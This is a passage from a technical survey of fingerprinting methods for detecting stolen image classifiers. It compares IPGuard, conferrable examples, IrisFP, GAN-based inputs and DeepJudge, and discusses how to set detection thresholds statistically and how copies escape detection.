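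They kept an image only if its score on the 36 models was at least 0.95. If just one model out of 18 did not behave as intended, the score fell to 17/18, or 0.944, so an image could pass only if all 36 models behaved as intended.

The images worked less well on models that had played no part in the search. With ε at 0.01, which allows a change of about 1% of a pixel's range, new extracted models matched on 85% of the inputs and new independent models on 42%. With ε at 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. The larger ε helped the owner recognise copies, but it raised the match rate much more for independent models, and the average score fell from 0.49 to 0.24. The score was nearly perfect on the 36 models used in the search because the inputs had partly adapted to them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that a larger collection would help.

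Even so, these inputs separated ten unseen extracted and independent models with an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard's. Every extracted model matched more often than every independent one, typically by about 30 percentage points. But ten models is a small sample, and the AUC doesn't show how high the independent models' matching rates were. A rate of 0.5 is ordinary for an independent model on these inputs, but it would have been strong evidence of theft on IPGuard's, where no independent CIFAR-10 model exceeded 0.09.

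Independent models match more often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Lukas and colleagues compared the inputs' original and final labels and found that similar pairs, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck, were the most common. A network that misclassifies an altered cat is more likely to call it a dog than anything else, so two unrelated networks often make the same mistake. They offer this as a partial explanation, and add that models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses. Confusion between similar classes also fits IPGuard's success with the least likely label, since few networks would mistake a cat for the class that least resembles it.

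The method also worked on 100 classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with tiny images, where the owner's collection included several architectures. Models extracted by various means matched on 76% to 99% of the inputs, and independent models matched on 34% to 61%.

Lukas and colleagues found two ways for a thief to defeat the fingerprint. One is adversarial training, in which the thief generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to resist them. Extracted models trained this way matched the original's labels on only 15% of the inputs at ε = 0.025, below the 75% threshold for that setting. They lost no accuracy, scoring 89.75% on CIFAR-10 compared with 89.30% for the original.

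The other is transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a network already trained on another task. A network trained on ImageNet32 and then on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the protected model escaped detection, but one made by the same procedure with CINIC, a related collection of images, was detected. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network learned CIFAR-10 so quickly, exceeding 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, that it had little time to learn behaviour specific to the protected model.

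The owner also has to train dozens of models to protect one, which is easy for a ResNet20 but may be impractical for a model that takes a lot of compute to train.

### Calculating the distance

With IPGuard, the model's owner finds a good *k* by trial and error. For their method, AnaFP, Yang and colleagues instead derived limits on the distance from the boundary. The owner starts with a training image that the protected model labels correctly and by a wide margin, then finds the smallest change, δ, that flips the label. Multiplying δ by a stretch factor τ, a little above 1, pushes the image past the boundary.

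To survive a thief's alterations, the image must go far enough. Let ‖δ‖ be the size of the smallest change. The stretched image lies (τ − 1)‖δ‖ past the boundary, and if the new label's lead grows at a rate *c* per unit of distance, that lead is about *c*(τ − 1)‖δ‖. If the alterations shift any logit by at most *h*, they can lower the winner by *h* and raise the runner-up by *h*, so they shrink the lead by at most 2*h*. The label therefore survives if

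τ > 1 + 2*h*/(*c*‖δ‖).

The image must not go so far that independent models change their answer. Suppose they label the original image correctly with a lead of at least *m*, and moving it by one unit shifts any of their logits by at most *L*. Moving it by τ‖δ‖ then shrinks their lead by at most 2*L*τ‖δ‖, so they keep the original label if

τ < *m*/(2*L*‖δ‖).

With ‖δ‖ = 0.5, *h* = 0.5, *c* = 10, *m* = 6 and *L* = 4, τ has to lie between 1.2 and 1.5. The owner picks a value well inside this interval. If an image's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, no distance is safe, so the owner discards the image.

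Yang and colleagues give the clearest account of the trade-off, but their guarantee is weaker than it seems. They had to estimate *h*, *m* and *L* from only six models of each kind. With cautious estimates, no image satisfied both limits. They got 56 usable inputs by taking the median values of *m* and *L* across the independent models, so about half of those models could violate the assumption behind the upper limit. Looser settings yielded more than 1,000 inputs, but these separated the models less well.

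With the 56 inputs, Yang and colleagues distinguished 120 copies from 120 independent models on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.957. Natural inputs that the protected model misclassified, chosen by the heuristic of Godinot and colleagues, reached 0.723, so careful construction improved detection considerably. Copies made by extraction were still hard to detect. The AUC was 0.756 for models trained to reproduce the protected model's outputs, a process called distillation, and 0.689 when the thief also pruned the copy.

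Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, changed where the inputs lie as well as their distance from the boundary. They move an image towards the place where the regions of all the labels meet, rather than across one boundary. With ten classes, the owner might aim for a probability of 0.30 for "truck" and about 0.08 for each of the other nine labels, so that "truck" leads by 0.22. Near a boundary with "frog" alone, "truck" would need a probability of about 0.61 for the same lead, which would put the image deeper inside the truck region.

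The argument is incomplete because an alteration could now push any of nine other labels above "truck", instead of just one. Bai and colleagues use points near such intersections to detect tampering because the labels of those points flip so easily. The IrisFP inputs are protected from such flips because they are deliberately built to give one label a lead.

Geng and colleagues also group their inputs into sets of five, each with one altered image and four slight variations of it. The owner gives each image a randomly chosen target label, so the protected model might label five nearly identical pictures "truck", "ship", "cat", "truck" and "deer". A copy should give most of the same labels, while an independent model will probably give all five pictures one label and so match on two at most. The owner keeps the groups that best separate a few copies from a few independent models, and counts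 how many groups a suspect model passes.

With 40 groups, or 200 queries, the AUC for a ResNet-18 network ranged from 0.854 on MNIST to 0.940 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. For a larger vision transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the AUC was 0.887. Adversarial training was still a problem, reducing the ResNet-18 AUC on Tiny-ImageNet to 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

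### Making inputs that look natural

A thief who recognises a test query can refuse to answer it or return a random label. Adversarial examples carry faint noise that a trained detector may pick up. Lukas and colleagues found their own inputs fairly hard to detect at ε of 0.025 or less, with a detector AUC of only 0.67, but easier to detect as ε grew. Several newer methods therefore use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator that makes images is trained against a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones.

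*NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) uses a GAN to create whole images instead of adding noise to existing ones. The method adjusts the random numbers fed to the generator until eight models derived from the protected one give one label and eight independent models give another. The images tend to be ambiguous, such as a green bird that one group labels a bird and the other a frog. The GAN's discriminator helps keep them realistic.

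A detector caught 0.3% of NaturalFinger's GAN-generated images, compared with 85% of IPGuard's images. But Yang and Lai had trained it on random noise and adversarial examples, with no GAN images. A thief who knew about NaturalFinger could train a detector on generated images, and it might catch many more of them.

As the thief fine-tuned a copy on more adversarial examples, the copy's matching rate dropped to zero on IPGuard's inputs but declined only slightly on NaturalFinger's images. In tests of two kinds of extraction across 15 architectures, the matching rates of stolen models were at least 70 percentage points higher than those of comparable independent models. However, the independent models were easier to tell apart than usual because they were trained on a different half of the training data. Rivals that train on the same public dataset would probably match more often.

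In *GanFinger*, Ren, Yan and colleagues (2023) keep the original photograph and use a GAN to design the change, aiming to make conferrable examples faster and with less visible changes. They trained the generator against 20 extracted and 20 independent models. Once trained, it can produce new inputs without a separate search for each, and it was about 6.6 times faster than an earlier method called MetaFinger.

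Ren and colleagues also address dishonest owners. Such an owner could pass off ordinary photographs as fingerprint inputs and accuse almost any competent rival, since independent models in their tests matched on 87% to 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. GanFinger therefore requires each original photograph to be paired with an altered version that the protected model labels differently. The score is the share of altered images on which the suspect repeats the new label, minus the share of originals on which the two models disagree. An exact copy scores 1. If the owner submits pairs of identical ordinary photographs, the protected model's label never changes within a pair, so the score can't rise above zero.

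Natural mistakes are of limited use because good models make too few of them. *Misclassification-driven Fingerprinting for DNNs Using Frequency-aware GANs* (Liu and Zhong, 2025) uses a generator to create more. The generator alters an image's frequency components, which describe everything from broad patches of colour to fine texture, until the protected model's output changes. A discriminator that examines both the picture and its frequencies trains the generator to keep the change inconspicuous. The owner then computes the usual matching rate. Unlike conferrable examples, these inputs require no extra copies or independent models. However, the training objective does not check whether independent models make the same mistake, so uniqueness depends on the protected model's own peculiarities.

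On Tiny-ImageNet, Liu and Zhong report an average AUC of 0.98 across six kinds of theft, including extraction with adversarial training. That is far better than the figures from Geng and colleagues on the same dataset, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. For example, two groups got very different results for MarginFinger, an earlier method by Liu and Zhong that uses a GAN to control the distance from the boundary. In Liu and Zhong's own 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.98 and identified extracted models perfectly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.671 overall and 0.554 against distillation. The gap evidently arose because the two groups protected different networks and used different sets of copies and rivals.

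*Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Models* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) builds test inputs from the protected model's training examples, without GANs or extra models. It sorts the examples into four groups by whether the model classifies them correctly and whether its loss (which is higher when the model gives the correct label less probability) is low or high. For CIFAR-10, it takes 80 examples from each group. It then alters these examples slightly to make the protected model more confident in its answers, and compares how often the suspect returns the same labels in each group. The confidently correct examples are meant to add stability, but such easy inputs probably add little evidence.

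Xu and colleagues applied the method to an unusually wide range of data: photographs, Chinese news articles and recordings of brain activity. For the news articles, they skipped the alteration step and used the selected examples as they were, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can.

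## How is the threshold set, and how strong is the evidence?

No theory gives the matching rate at which an owner should call a model stolen. The same rate can mean different things on different inputs, as independent models' scores on conferrable examples and on IPGuard's inputs showed. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) likewise argue that matching on 10% or 20% of outputs can't by itself show that one language model derives from another, because unrelated models sometimes agree and heavy fine-tuning reduces the agreement of real derivatives.

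The owner therefore has to collect or train independent models, measure their matching rates on the chosen inputs, and set the threshold from those rates. These models should be different from the ones used to choose the inputs. The inputs are partly fitted to those earlier models, as the conferrable examples were, so reusing them would make the threshold too low.

### Rules for setting the threshold

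The simplest rule is to put the threshold in the gap between the scores of pirated models and those of independent models. For IPGuard on CIFAR-10, the gap ran from 0.09 to 0.71, so an owner might choose the midpoint, 0.40. But the gap depends on the most extreme model in each group, so testing more models can shrink the gap or even close it, but never widen it. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 0.97 on CIFAR-100, but when *LiteGuard* tested IPGuard on the same dataset with 91 pirated and 100 independent models, the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the AUC was only 0.708.

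A different rule limits the rate of false accusations. The owner scores a pool of independent models and raises the threshold until it flags at most 5% of them. With 100 models, the threshold would go just above the sixth-highest score. Godinot and colleagues then report TPR@5%, the share of stolen models that score above this threshold. The owner can set the threshold without any stolen copies, but needs some to estimate how many thefts it will miss. However, 5% is a convention for comparing methods, and an owner who used it to decide whom to take to court would accuse one in twenty innocent rivals. Even if the threshold flags only five of 100 independent models, the true rate for models of that kind could be as high as 10%.

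The third approach comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, who built a testing tool called DeepJudge. It measures distances between models instead of matches, so a low score is suspicious. One of its distances is the difference between two models' accuracies on adversarial examples built for the protected model. The owner measures this distance for *N* independent models and calculates a 99% lower bound from their mean and standard deviation *s*. The threshold is the bound multiplied by a "relaxing" factor α:

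threshold = α × (mean − *t* × *s*/√*N*),

where *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is 2.5 for 24 models. Chen, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.9 for tests that use only a model's outputs and 0.6 for tests that look inside it.

The formula gives a 99% lower bound on the mean distance of independent models, so the next independent model can easily fall below it. For handwritten digits, the 24 independent models had a mean distance of about 0.959 and a standard deviation of about 0.024. The formula gives a bound of 0.946, whereas a 99% bound for the next single model would be about 0.897. Multiplying 0.946 by 0.9 gives 0.851, which matches the published threshold of 0.852 apart from rounding. Half of the 24 models had learned from different training images, and their distances averaged 0.949 with a standard deviation of 0.029. If those distances are roughly normally distributed,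 about 46% of such models fall below 0.946.

Collecting more models makes this worse, because the bound on the mean then moves closer to the mean itself, and about half of all independent models lie below the mean. DeepJudge prevents false accusations by multiplying the bound by 0.9, a factor Chen, Wang and colleagues chose by experiment. This was enough for their models because the distances varied so little. If 24 independent models instead had a mean distance of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the bound would be 0.749. The threshold would then be 0.9 × 0.749, or 0.674, and it would flag about one independent model in ten.

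The paper also incorrectly states that the false positive rate increases as α decreases. DeepJudge flags models whose distance is below the threshold, and a smaller α lowers the threshold, so it flags fewer copies and fewer independent models. A smaller α therefore gives an owner fewer false accusations but more missed copies.

### Measuring how far apart the groups are

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every copy scores 0.90 and every independent model 0.10 on one set of inputs, while on another set every copy scores 0.52 and every independent model 0.50. The AUC is 1 in both cases, but with the second set, pruning a copy a little more or testing a slightly more similar independent model would lead to a wrong verdict.

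Cao and colleagues therefore introduced the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves, or ARUC. For a threshold τ, let *R*(τ) be the share of copies that the owner flags and *U*(τ) the share of independent models that the owner clears. Then

ARUC = ∫₀¹ min{*R*(τ), *U*(τ)} dτ.

For the first set of inputs, *R* and *U* both equal 1 at any threshold between 0.10 and 0.90, and one of them is 0 at any other threshold, so the ARUC is 0.80. For the second set, the ARUC is 0.02.

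ARUC is an improvement, but it doesn't measure the gap between the lowest-scoring copy and the highest-scoring independent model. When the groups don't overlap, every threshold below the gap catches all the copies, so *U* is the smaller quantity there, and *R* is the smaller quantity above the gap. ARUC is the sum of those two areas and the width of the gap, which equals the mean score of the copies minus the mean score of the independent models. One badly altered copy hardly changes that difference, although it may be the copy the owner needs to catch. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard's ARUC is 0.94, while the gap is 0.62.

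ARUC can also rank a method that makes errors above one that makes none. On CIFAR-10, the one-step fast gradient sign method had an ARUC of 0.63 and its iterative version had 0.59, but only the iterative version separated the copies from the independent models without error. The one-step method's copies scored much higher on average, which outweighed the overlap between its copies' scores and those of the independent models. An owner should look at the lowest-scoring copy and the highest-scoring independent model as well as the ARUC.

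### Noise from the inputs and differences between models

A matching rate is uncertain partly because the owner could have built a different set of inputs. If a suspect model matches on a fraction *p* of *n* separately chosen inputs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In IPGuard's CIFAR-10 tests, the most heavily pruned copy matched on 71 of 100 inputs, which gives a standard error of about 0.045. Its rate over all the inputs IPGuard might have built is therefore probably between 0.62 and 0.80. Using four times as many inputs would halve the standard error.

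The formula assumes that a match on one input doesn't make a match on another more likely. Near-copies of one picture break this assumption, because a suspect model tends to treat them alike. Geng and colleagues make 200 queries with IrisFP in groups of five similar images, so these queries probably carry less information than 200 unrelated ones would.

Independent models also differ from one another in their true matching rates, and more queries don't reduce this variation. Suppose these rates average 0.42 and have a standard deviation of 0.10. When the owner tests each model on 100 inputs, noise from the choice of inputs raises the standard deviation of the measured rates to about 0.11. With 10,000 inputs it is 0.10, so a hundred times as many queries hardly helps the owner tell stolen models from independent ones.

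This probably explains why Cao and colleagues gained almost nothing by going from 100 inputs to 10,000. Similarly, when Godinot and colleagues compared many fingerprinting methods on two benchmarks, most methods improved up to 50 queries on one benchmark and 100 on the other, then levelled off. A few methods that compare a model's answers across pairs of inputs got worse between 100 and 400 queries.

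### What zero false accusations can prove

Cao and colleagues could have used a threshold of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 without flagging any of their 80 independent models. This doesn't mean that the rate of false accusations is zero. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of flagging none of *N* randomly drawn independent models is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper limit:

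*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*).

| Independent models tested, none flagged | 95% upper limit on false accusations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For ImageNet, Cao and colleagues had only ten independent models. All ten scored far below every copy, but this calculation alone can't rule out that one independent model in four would be flagged. The size of the gap is some further reassurance. Using it to reduce the one-in-four figure would require an assumption about how the scores of untested models are distributed, and ten models are too few to check that assumption.

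The limit also applies only to models like the 80 CIFAR-10 models tested, none of which came from a rival company with its own data and training methods. Ten were random forests, which no serious rival would sell as image classifiers. Only ten were VGG16 networks, a popular design, so the limit for a rival that uses VGG16 is 26% rather than 3.7%.

More independent models would help, but *LiteGuard* points out that public models are scarce in many fields and that training new ones takes a lot of computing. It enlarges its collection with checkpoints, snapshots of a model saved during training. These helped it find better fingerprints even when it trained just one independent model. They would help much less with the threshold, because twenty snapshots from one training run are too similar to replace twenty separately trained models.

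### Why guessing is the wrong baseline

Comparing the suspect with random guessing takes less work, but it can show only that the suspect isn't guessing, not that it was stolen. On a ten-class task, a model that guesses matches 10% of the time. If a suspect matches on 42 of 100 inputs, the probability of a guesser doing so well is less than one in a trillion. But new independent models also match 42% of the time, on average, on one of Lukas and colleagues' sets of inputs.

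Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, tried to identify which public network a developer had used as the starting point for a classifier. For each candidate network, they made pairs of different images that its early layers process almost identically, and counted how often the classifier gave both images the same label. A classifier that picks among *c* labels at random does this with probability 1/*c*, so they first proposed a threshold of 1.5/*c*. Because this is close to zero when there are many classes, they trained some classifiers of their own, found that a threshold of 0.3 separated the right candidates from the wrong ones fairly well, and used whichever threshold was higher.

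Even then, they wrongly linked 5 of 36 classifiers trained from scratch to one of the candidates. In another case, a wrong candidate scored 0.86 for a classifier of handwritten digits. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that the classifier put many unfamiliar images in the same class whatever they looked like. This can easily produce a high score, because if a model gives one label to 90% of unfamiliar images, two of them chosen at random will get the same label at least 81% of the time.

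Nikolić and colleagues use a better baseline. They send random prompts to a suspect language model, its supposed parent and several unrelated control models, and compare the next token (a word or piece of a word) each returns. They classify the suspect as derived from the parent only if it matches the parent significantly more often than it matches every control. The controls account for prompts that most models complete the same way.

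However, the significance test used by Nikolić and colleagues accounts only for noise from the prompts. If a suspect agreed with the parent on 42% of 10,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%, the difference would be statistically significant, but it might only mean that the parent and the suspect had similar training data. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that similar data can cause false positives and that the result depends on the choice of controls. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independent language models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative.

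Theory does provide a threshold for some tests, because the owner has made a random choice that could not have influenced an independent model. One such test uses a watermark with random labels, which an independent model matches only by chance. With 100 trigger images and ten classes, a threshold of 0.25 would flag an independent model only about once in 76,000 draws of the labels. This reasoning doesn't apply to fingerprint inputs with random target labels, such as those of IrisFP, because the owner alters those images until the protected model gives the target label, and the alteration may push other models towards it too.

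Kuditipudi and colleagues base their test on a random choice that many owners of language models have already made, the shuffled order of their training data. A model tends to memorize examples from late in training better than early ones. The owner measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example, and correlates this with the example's position in the shuffled order. That order is random with respect to an independent model, even one trained on exactly the same data. To see how large a correlation could arise by chance, the owner reshuffles the list many times and recalculates. If the true order gives a higher correlation than all of 999 reshuffled ones, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

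The reshuffled lists take the place of independent models and require almost no computation. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues used a known formula for the correlation instead of reshuffling, so they could calculate much smaller p-values. The p-value was around one in 100 million or less for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo language models they tested. The owner needs a record of the training order and a way to obtain or estimate the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text. The method therefore can't set a threshold for an ordinary matching rate, but it shows what an exact test requires.

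### How many flagged models are really stolen

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most accusations can be false if theft is rare. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models on a marketplace, of which 10 are stolen. In tests by Godinot and colleagues, IPGuard caught 94% of pruned copies at a false-accusation rate of 5%. At these rates, the owner would flag on average 9.4 of the stolen models and 49.5 of the 990 others, so only about 16% of the flagged models would be stolen.

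A flagged model is much more likely to be stolen if the owner already had good reason to suspect it. Suppose half of the 1,000 models are stolen, perhaps because the owner tests only companies that hired its former engineers. The owner then flags 470 stolen models and 25 others, so about 95% of the flagged models are stolen. A flag multiplies the odds of theft by 0.94/0.05, or about 19, in both cases. It raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:5 when 1% of the models are stolen, and from 1:1 to about 19:1 when half are.

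In the marketplace example, the false-accusation rate would have to be about 0.05% for 95% of the flagged models to be stolen. Showing a rate this low with 95% confidence would require testing about 6,000 independent models without a single false accusation, far more than any experiment described so far has tested.

The example treats all flagged models alike, but a suspect that matches on every input is more suspicious than one just above the threshold. How much more depends on how often independent models reach such scores, which the owner knows least about. Published precision figures also depend on the share of stolen models among those tested. Nikolić and colleagues report a precision of 90–95%, which is the share of derivations identified by their test that were real. An owner searching among mostly unrelated models should expect a lower figure.

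### What the score is for in a dispute

These numbers fit the modest role most researchers give the test. Chen, Wang and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, don't want a verdict to rest on a single score, so they combine several measurements and use more detailed tests when they can see inside the suspect model. Nikolić and colleagues note that a verdict may lead a company to investigate or take legal action, or make developers withdraw and retrain a model, so a mistake is harmful in either case.

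A matching rate is therefore best used for screening. Measuring it costs little and needs only the suspect's public service, so an owner can use it to decide which rivals to investigate further. The owner would then compare weights and training records, which normally requires the rival's cooperation or a court order.

No court or regulator appears to have published a decision based on a matching rate. The closest case concerns Douyin's model for turning users' photographs and videos into animated characters. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, accused the company Yiruike of using the model in an app called B612. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court ruled for Douyin on appeal on March 31, 2025, under China's law against unfair competition rather than its copyright law. The court found the two models highly similar in architecture and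 in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts of the network that detect visual patterns. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

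## When does a stolen model escape, and do other measures catch it?

A stolen model escapes detection when its matching rate falls below the owner's threshold. This can happen even when the copy still works well for customers, because fingerprint inputs lie close to the decision boundary, while most customers' images lie far from it.

### Why each kind of change lowers the score

Fine-tuning and pruning move the decision boundary that the copy inherited from the protected model. Suppose a fingerprint input lies just inside the "truck" region. If the boundary moves past it, the copy labels it "frog" and the owner counts a mismatch. An ordinary photograph of a truck usually lies much deeper in the region, so its label stays the same after this shift, and the copy's accuracy hardly changes.

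Extraction produces a new model with its own decision boundary, and the protected model's answers constrain that boundary only near the images the thief sent. A label shows which side of the boundary an image is on, while probabilities also show roughly how close the boundary is. Models extracted from probabilities should therefore be easier to recognise, and Godinot and colleagues found that they are. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of independent models, IPGuard caught 64% of the models extracted from probabilities but only 12% of those extracted from labels. So an owner who hides the probabilities to make extraction harder may also make the copies harder to detect.

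In adversarial training, the thief trains the stolen model to give a slightly altered image the same label as the original. This moves the model's decision boundary away from the area where IPGuard and similar methods place their test inputs. If the protected model labels an altered image of a frog "truck", the copy returns "frog", as an independent model would. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained stolen CIFAR-10 models this way, the copies matched the protected model's labels on an average of 4.2% of IPGuard's inputs, compared with 2% to 3% for independent models.

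Adversarial training can make a stolen copy less accurate, but the size of the drop varies. The copies made by Chen, Wang and colleagues were 74.5% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the original. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, the accuracy of one group of extracted models fell only from 86.2% to 83.6%, and Lukas and colleagues found no loss.

### Results on shared benchmarks

Godinot and colleagues ran several methods on the same stolen and independent models, with 100 queries each. The models came from two existing benchmarks, ModelReuse (photographs of flowers and dogs) and SACBench (CIFAR-10). The table gives TPR@5%, the share of stolen models each method caught while falsely accusing at most 5% of independent models. SAC is the correlation score of Guan and colleagues.

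| Inputs or method | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Extracted from probabilities | Extracted from labels | Extracted from labels, then adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Misclassified images | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Random images | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

IPGuard and the misclassified-image heuristic both count matching labels, so the gap between IPGuard's 0.02 and the heuristic's 0.92 comes from the images they test. Adversarial training makes a copy resist altered images, but it doesn't correct the mistakes the copy inherited on unaltered ones. IPGuard's 0.02 is lower than the 0.05 an owner would expect from flagging models at random.

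The heuristic caught 92% of the extracted models that had adversarial training but only 46% of those without it, though the two figures cover different sets of models. The 92% comes from SACBench alone, because only SACBench includes adversarially trained copies. The 46% also includes the flower and dog models from ModelReuse, where stolen and independent models were much harder to tell apart.

Godinot and colleagues warn that these benchmarks are too easy. Nearly every method catches all the fine-tuned copies, even one that simply uses random images as the fingerprint. They found that the SACBench models vary too little and that the gap between the stolen and independent models is too wide.

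The accuracies that Guan and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 models help explain this gap. The protected model was 87.3% accurate and its fine-tuned copies about 88%, but the independent models of three designs averaged only 82%, 81% and 77%. A model with 77% accuracy can't agree with one with 87.3% accuracy on more than 89.7% of test images. Only the independent models of the fourth design, at 87.8%, were as accurate as the protected model. A commercial rival would probably be about as accurate as the owner's model, and so harder to tell from a copy.

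A perfect score on fine-tuned copies is therefore weak evidence that a method works well. Extracted models are a more informative test, and even SAC missed two in five of those extracted from labels. Godinot and colleagues argue that researchers should treat extraction as a separate problem, since it is harder to detect and takes the thief much more work.

They also improved IPGuard with a simple change. Starting its search from images that the protected model already misclassified raised the share of stolen ModelReuse models it caught by 10 percentage points.

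### Why do two tests of IPGuard disagree?

Cao and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 copies still matched the protected model on all 100 of IPGuard's inputs after being fine-tuned or having up to 40% of their weights pruned. But when Chen, Wang and colleagues rebuilt IPGuard to compare it with DeepJudge, fine-tuning all of a copy's layers or pruning just 20% of its weights drastically lowered the matching rate. They concluded that IPGuard could not identify these copies.

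The two groups worked quite differently:

| | Cao and colleagues | Chen, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | ResNet20, 91% accurate | ResNet20 trained on half the data, 84.8% accurate |
| IPGuard inputs | 100, with the lead *k* tuned for each dataset | 1,000, with *k* = 10 for every dataset |
| Data for fine-tuning | The original training data | A small set of similar data, with random rotations and shifts |
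| Accuracy after fine-tuning all layers | 92% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy after pruning 20% of weights | 91% | 81.7% |

The disagreement may come from how strongly the copies were altered. Fine-tuning by Chen, Wang and colleagues lowered the copies' accuracy by about five points, so it must have changed the label on at least 5% of ordinary test images. It probably changed far more labels near the boundary. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning slightly improved the copy. The number of inputs can't explain the disagreement, because a larger set only makes the matching rate less noisy.

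A higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, could have caused such a difference. Neither paper gives the rates used for fine-tuning. Chen, Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate and the amount of fine-tuning data, and increasing either moved the copies significantly further from the original, as measured by DeepJudge's own distances. At four times the usual learning rate, the copies also lost about 20% of their accuracy. But the team didn't repeat the experiment with IPGuard's matching rate.

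Another possible factor is how far past the boundary the inputs lie. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly with projected gradient descent, which makes adversarial examples in many small steps while limiting how much any pixel may change. The protected model mislabelled almost all the altered images, and a copy that labelled any of those mislabelled images correctly did not match it on them.

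When pixels could change by at most 1% of their range, the fully fine-tuned copies labelled 73% of the images correctly, so they could have matched on at most about 27%. Copies made in the same way labelled 19% correctly when the limit on the inputs was raised to 3%, and only 5% when it was raised to 9%. But a larger limit also fools independent models, which labelled 99% of the images correctly at the smallest limit and only 57% at the largest.

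The results were even clearer for the Carlini and Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. In the tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the fully fine-tuned copies labelled 90.5% of the images made this way correctly, so their matching rate was at most about 10%. Cao and colleagues had found a matching rate of 1.00 for this method too, but they had tuned how far its inputs went past the boundary. Since a different method gave the same contrast, the way Chen, Wang and colleagues rebuilt IPGuard can't be the only cause of the disagreement. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues don't report checking their version against the published results, so an error could still have contributed.

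Training the protected model on half the data seems a less likely cause. Guan and colleagues also trained theirs on half the data, and IPGuard still separated their fine-tuned and pruned copies from independent models with an AUC of 1.00.

Part of the conflict may also come from how researchers score the test. The AUC depends only on the order of the matching rates, so the copies' rates could have fallen sharply even in some experiments that reported near-perfect detection, as long as they stayed above those of the independent models.

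The most likely explanation is that Chen, Wang and colleagues altered their copies more and used inputs so close to the boundary that the alterations changed their labels. *LiteGuard* provides evidence that the degree of alteration matters. In its tests on CIFAR-100, IPGuard had an AUC of 0.990 for fine-tuned copies but only 0.742 for pruned ones, which had lost between 10% and 90% of their weights. Some of the most heavily pruned copies may have been useless to a thief. An owner should still treat the figures from Cao and colleagues as a best case, and should fine-tune and prune some copies of its own model before choosing *k* or a threshold.

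### Counting any wrong label

DeepJudge tries to catch altered copies with a more forgiving measure, the robustness distance. The owner makes a set of adversarial examples for the protected model and finds the share that each model labels correctly. If these shares are *r* for the protected model and *r*′ for the suspect, then

robustness distance = |*r*′ − *r*|.

A small distance is suspicious. If the protected model gets every input wrong, *r* is zero and the distance is the suspect's accuracy on the altered images. One minus the distance is then the share of inputs the suspect gets wrong. This share includes every match, because the protected model's label is always wrong, so it can never be below the matching rate.

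The same inequality holds when the protected model gets some inputs right, because two models with accuracies *r* and *r*′ can't match on more than 1 − |*r*′ − *r*| of the inputs. But the distance is then less meaningful. If each model is right on exactly the half of the inputs that the other gets wrong, the distance is zero even though the models never agree.

With robustness distance, the owner can still recognise a copy after its mistakes have changed. Suppose the owner alters 100 photographs of frogs until the protected model gets them all wrong. A heavily pruned copy returns the protected model's label on 50, a different wrong label on 30 and "frog" on 20. Its matching rate is 0.50, but one minus its robustness distance is 0.80. An independent model returns the same wrong label as the protected model on 5, another wrong label on 15 and "frog" on 80, so its matching rate is 0.05 and one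 minus its robustness distance is 0.20. The gap between the copy and the independent model is 0.45 by matching rate and 0.60 by robustness distance.

The risk is that any easily fooled model looks stolen. If another independent model returns the protected model's label on 5 of 100 images and some other wrong label on 55, its matching rate is only 0.05, but one minus its distance is 0.60.

Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the robustness distance with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the two models' probabilities. Their test, DeepJudge, counts a distance at or below the threshold as a vote for copying. The table gives their average results on CIFAR-10.

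| Suspect model | Accuracy | Robustness distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, last layer fine-tuned | 82.1% | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Copy, all layers fine-tuned | 79.9% | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Copy, 20% of weights pruned | 81.7% | 0.155 | 0.128 |
| Copy, 60% of weights pruned | 81.1% | 0.318 | 0.233 |
| Extracted with CIFAR-100 images | 74.4% | 0.715 | 0.436 |
| Extracted with artificial images | 67.1% | 0.144 | 0.249 |
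| Copy with adversarial training | 74.5% | 0.939 | 0.637 |
| Independent, same training data | 84.2% | 0.920 | 0.603 |
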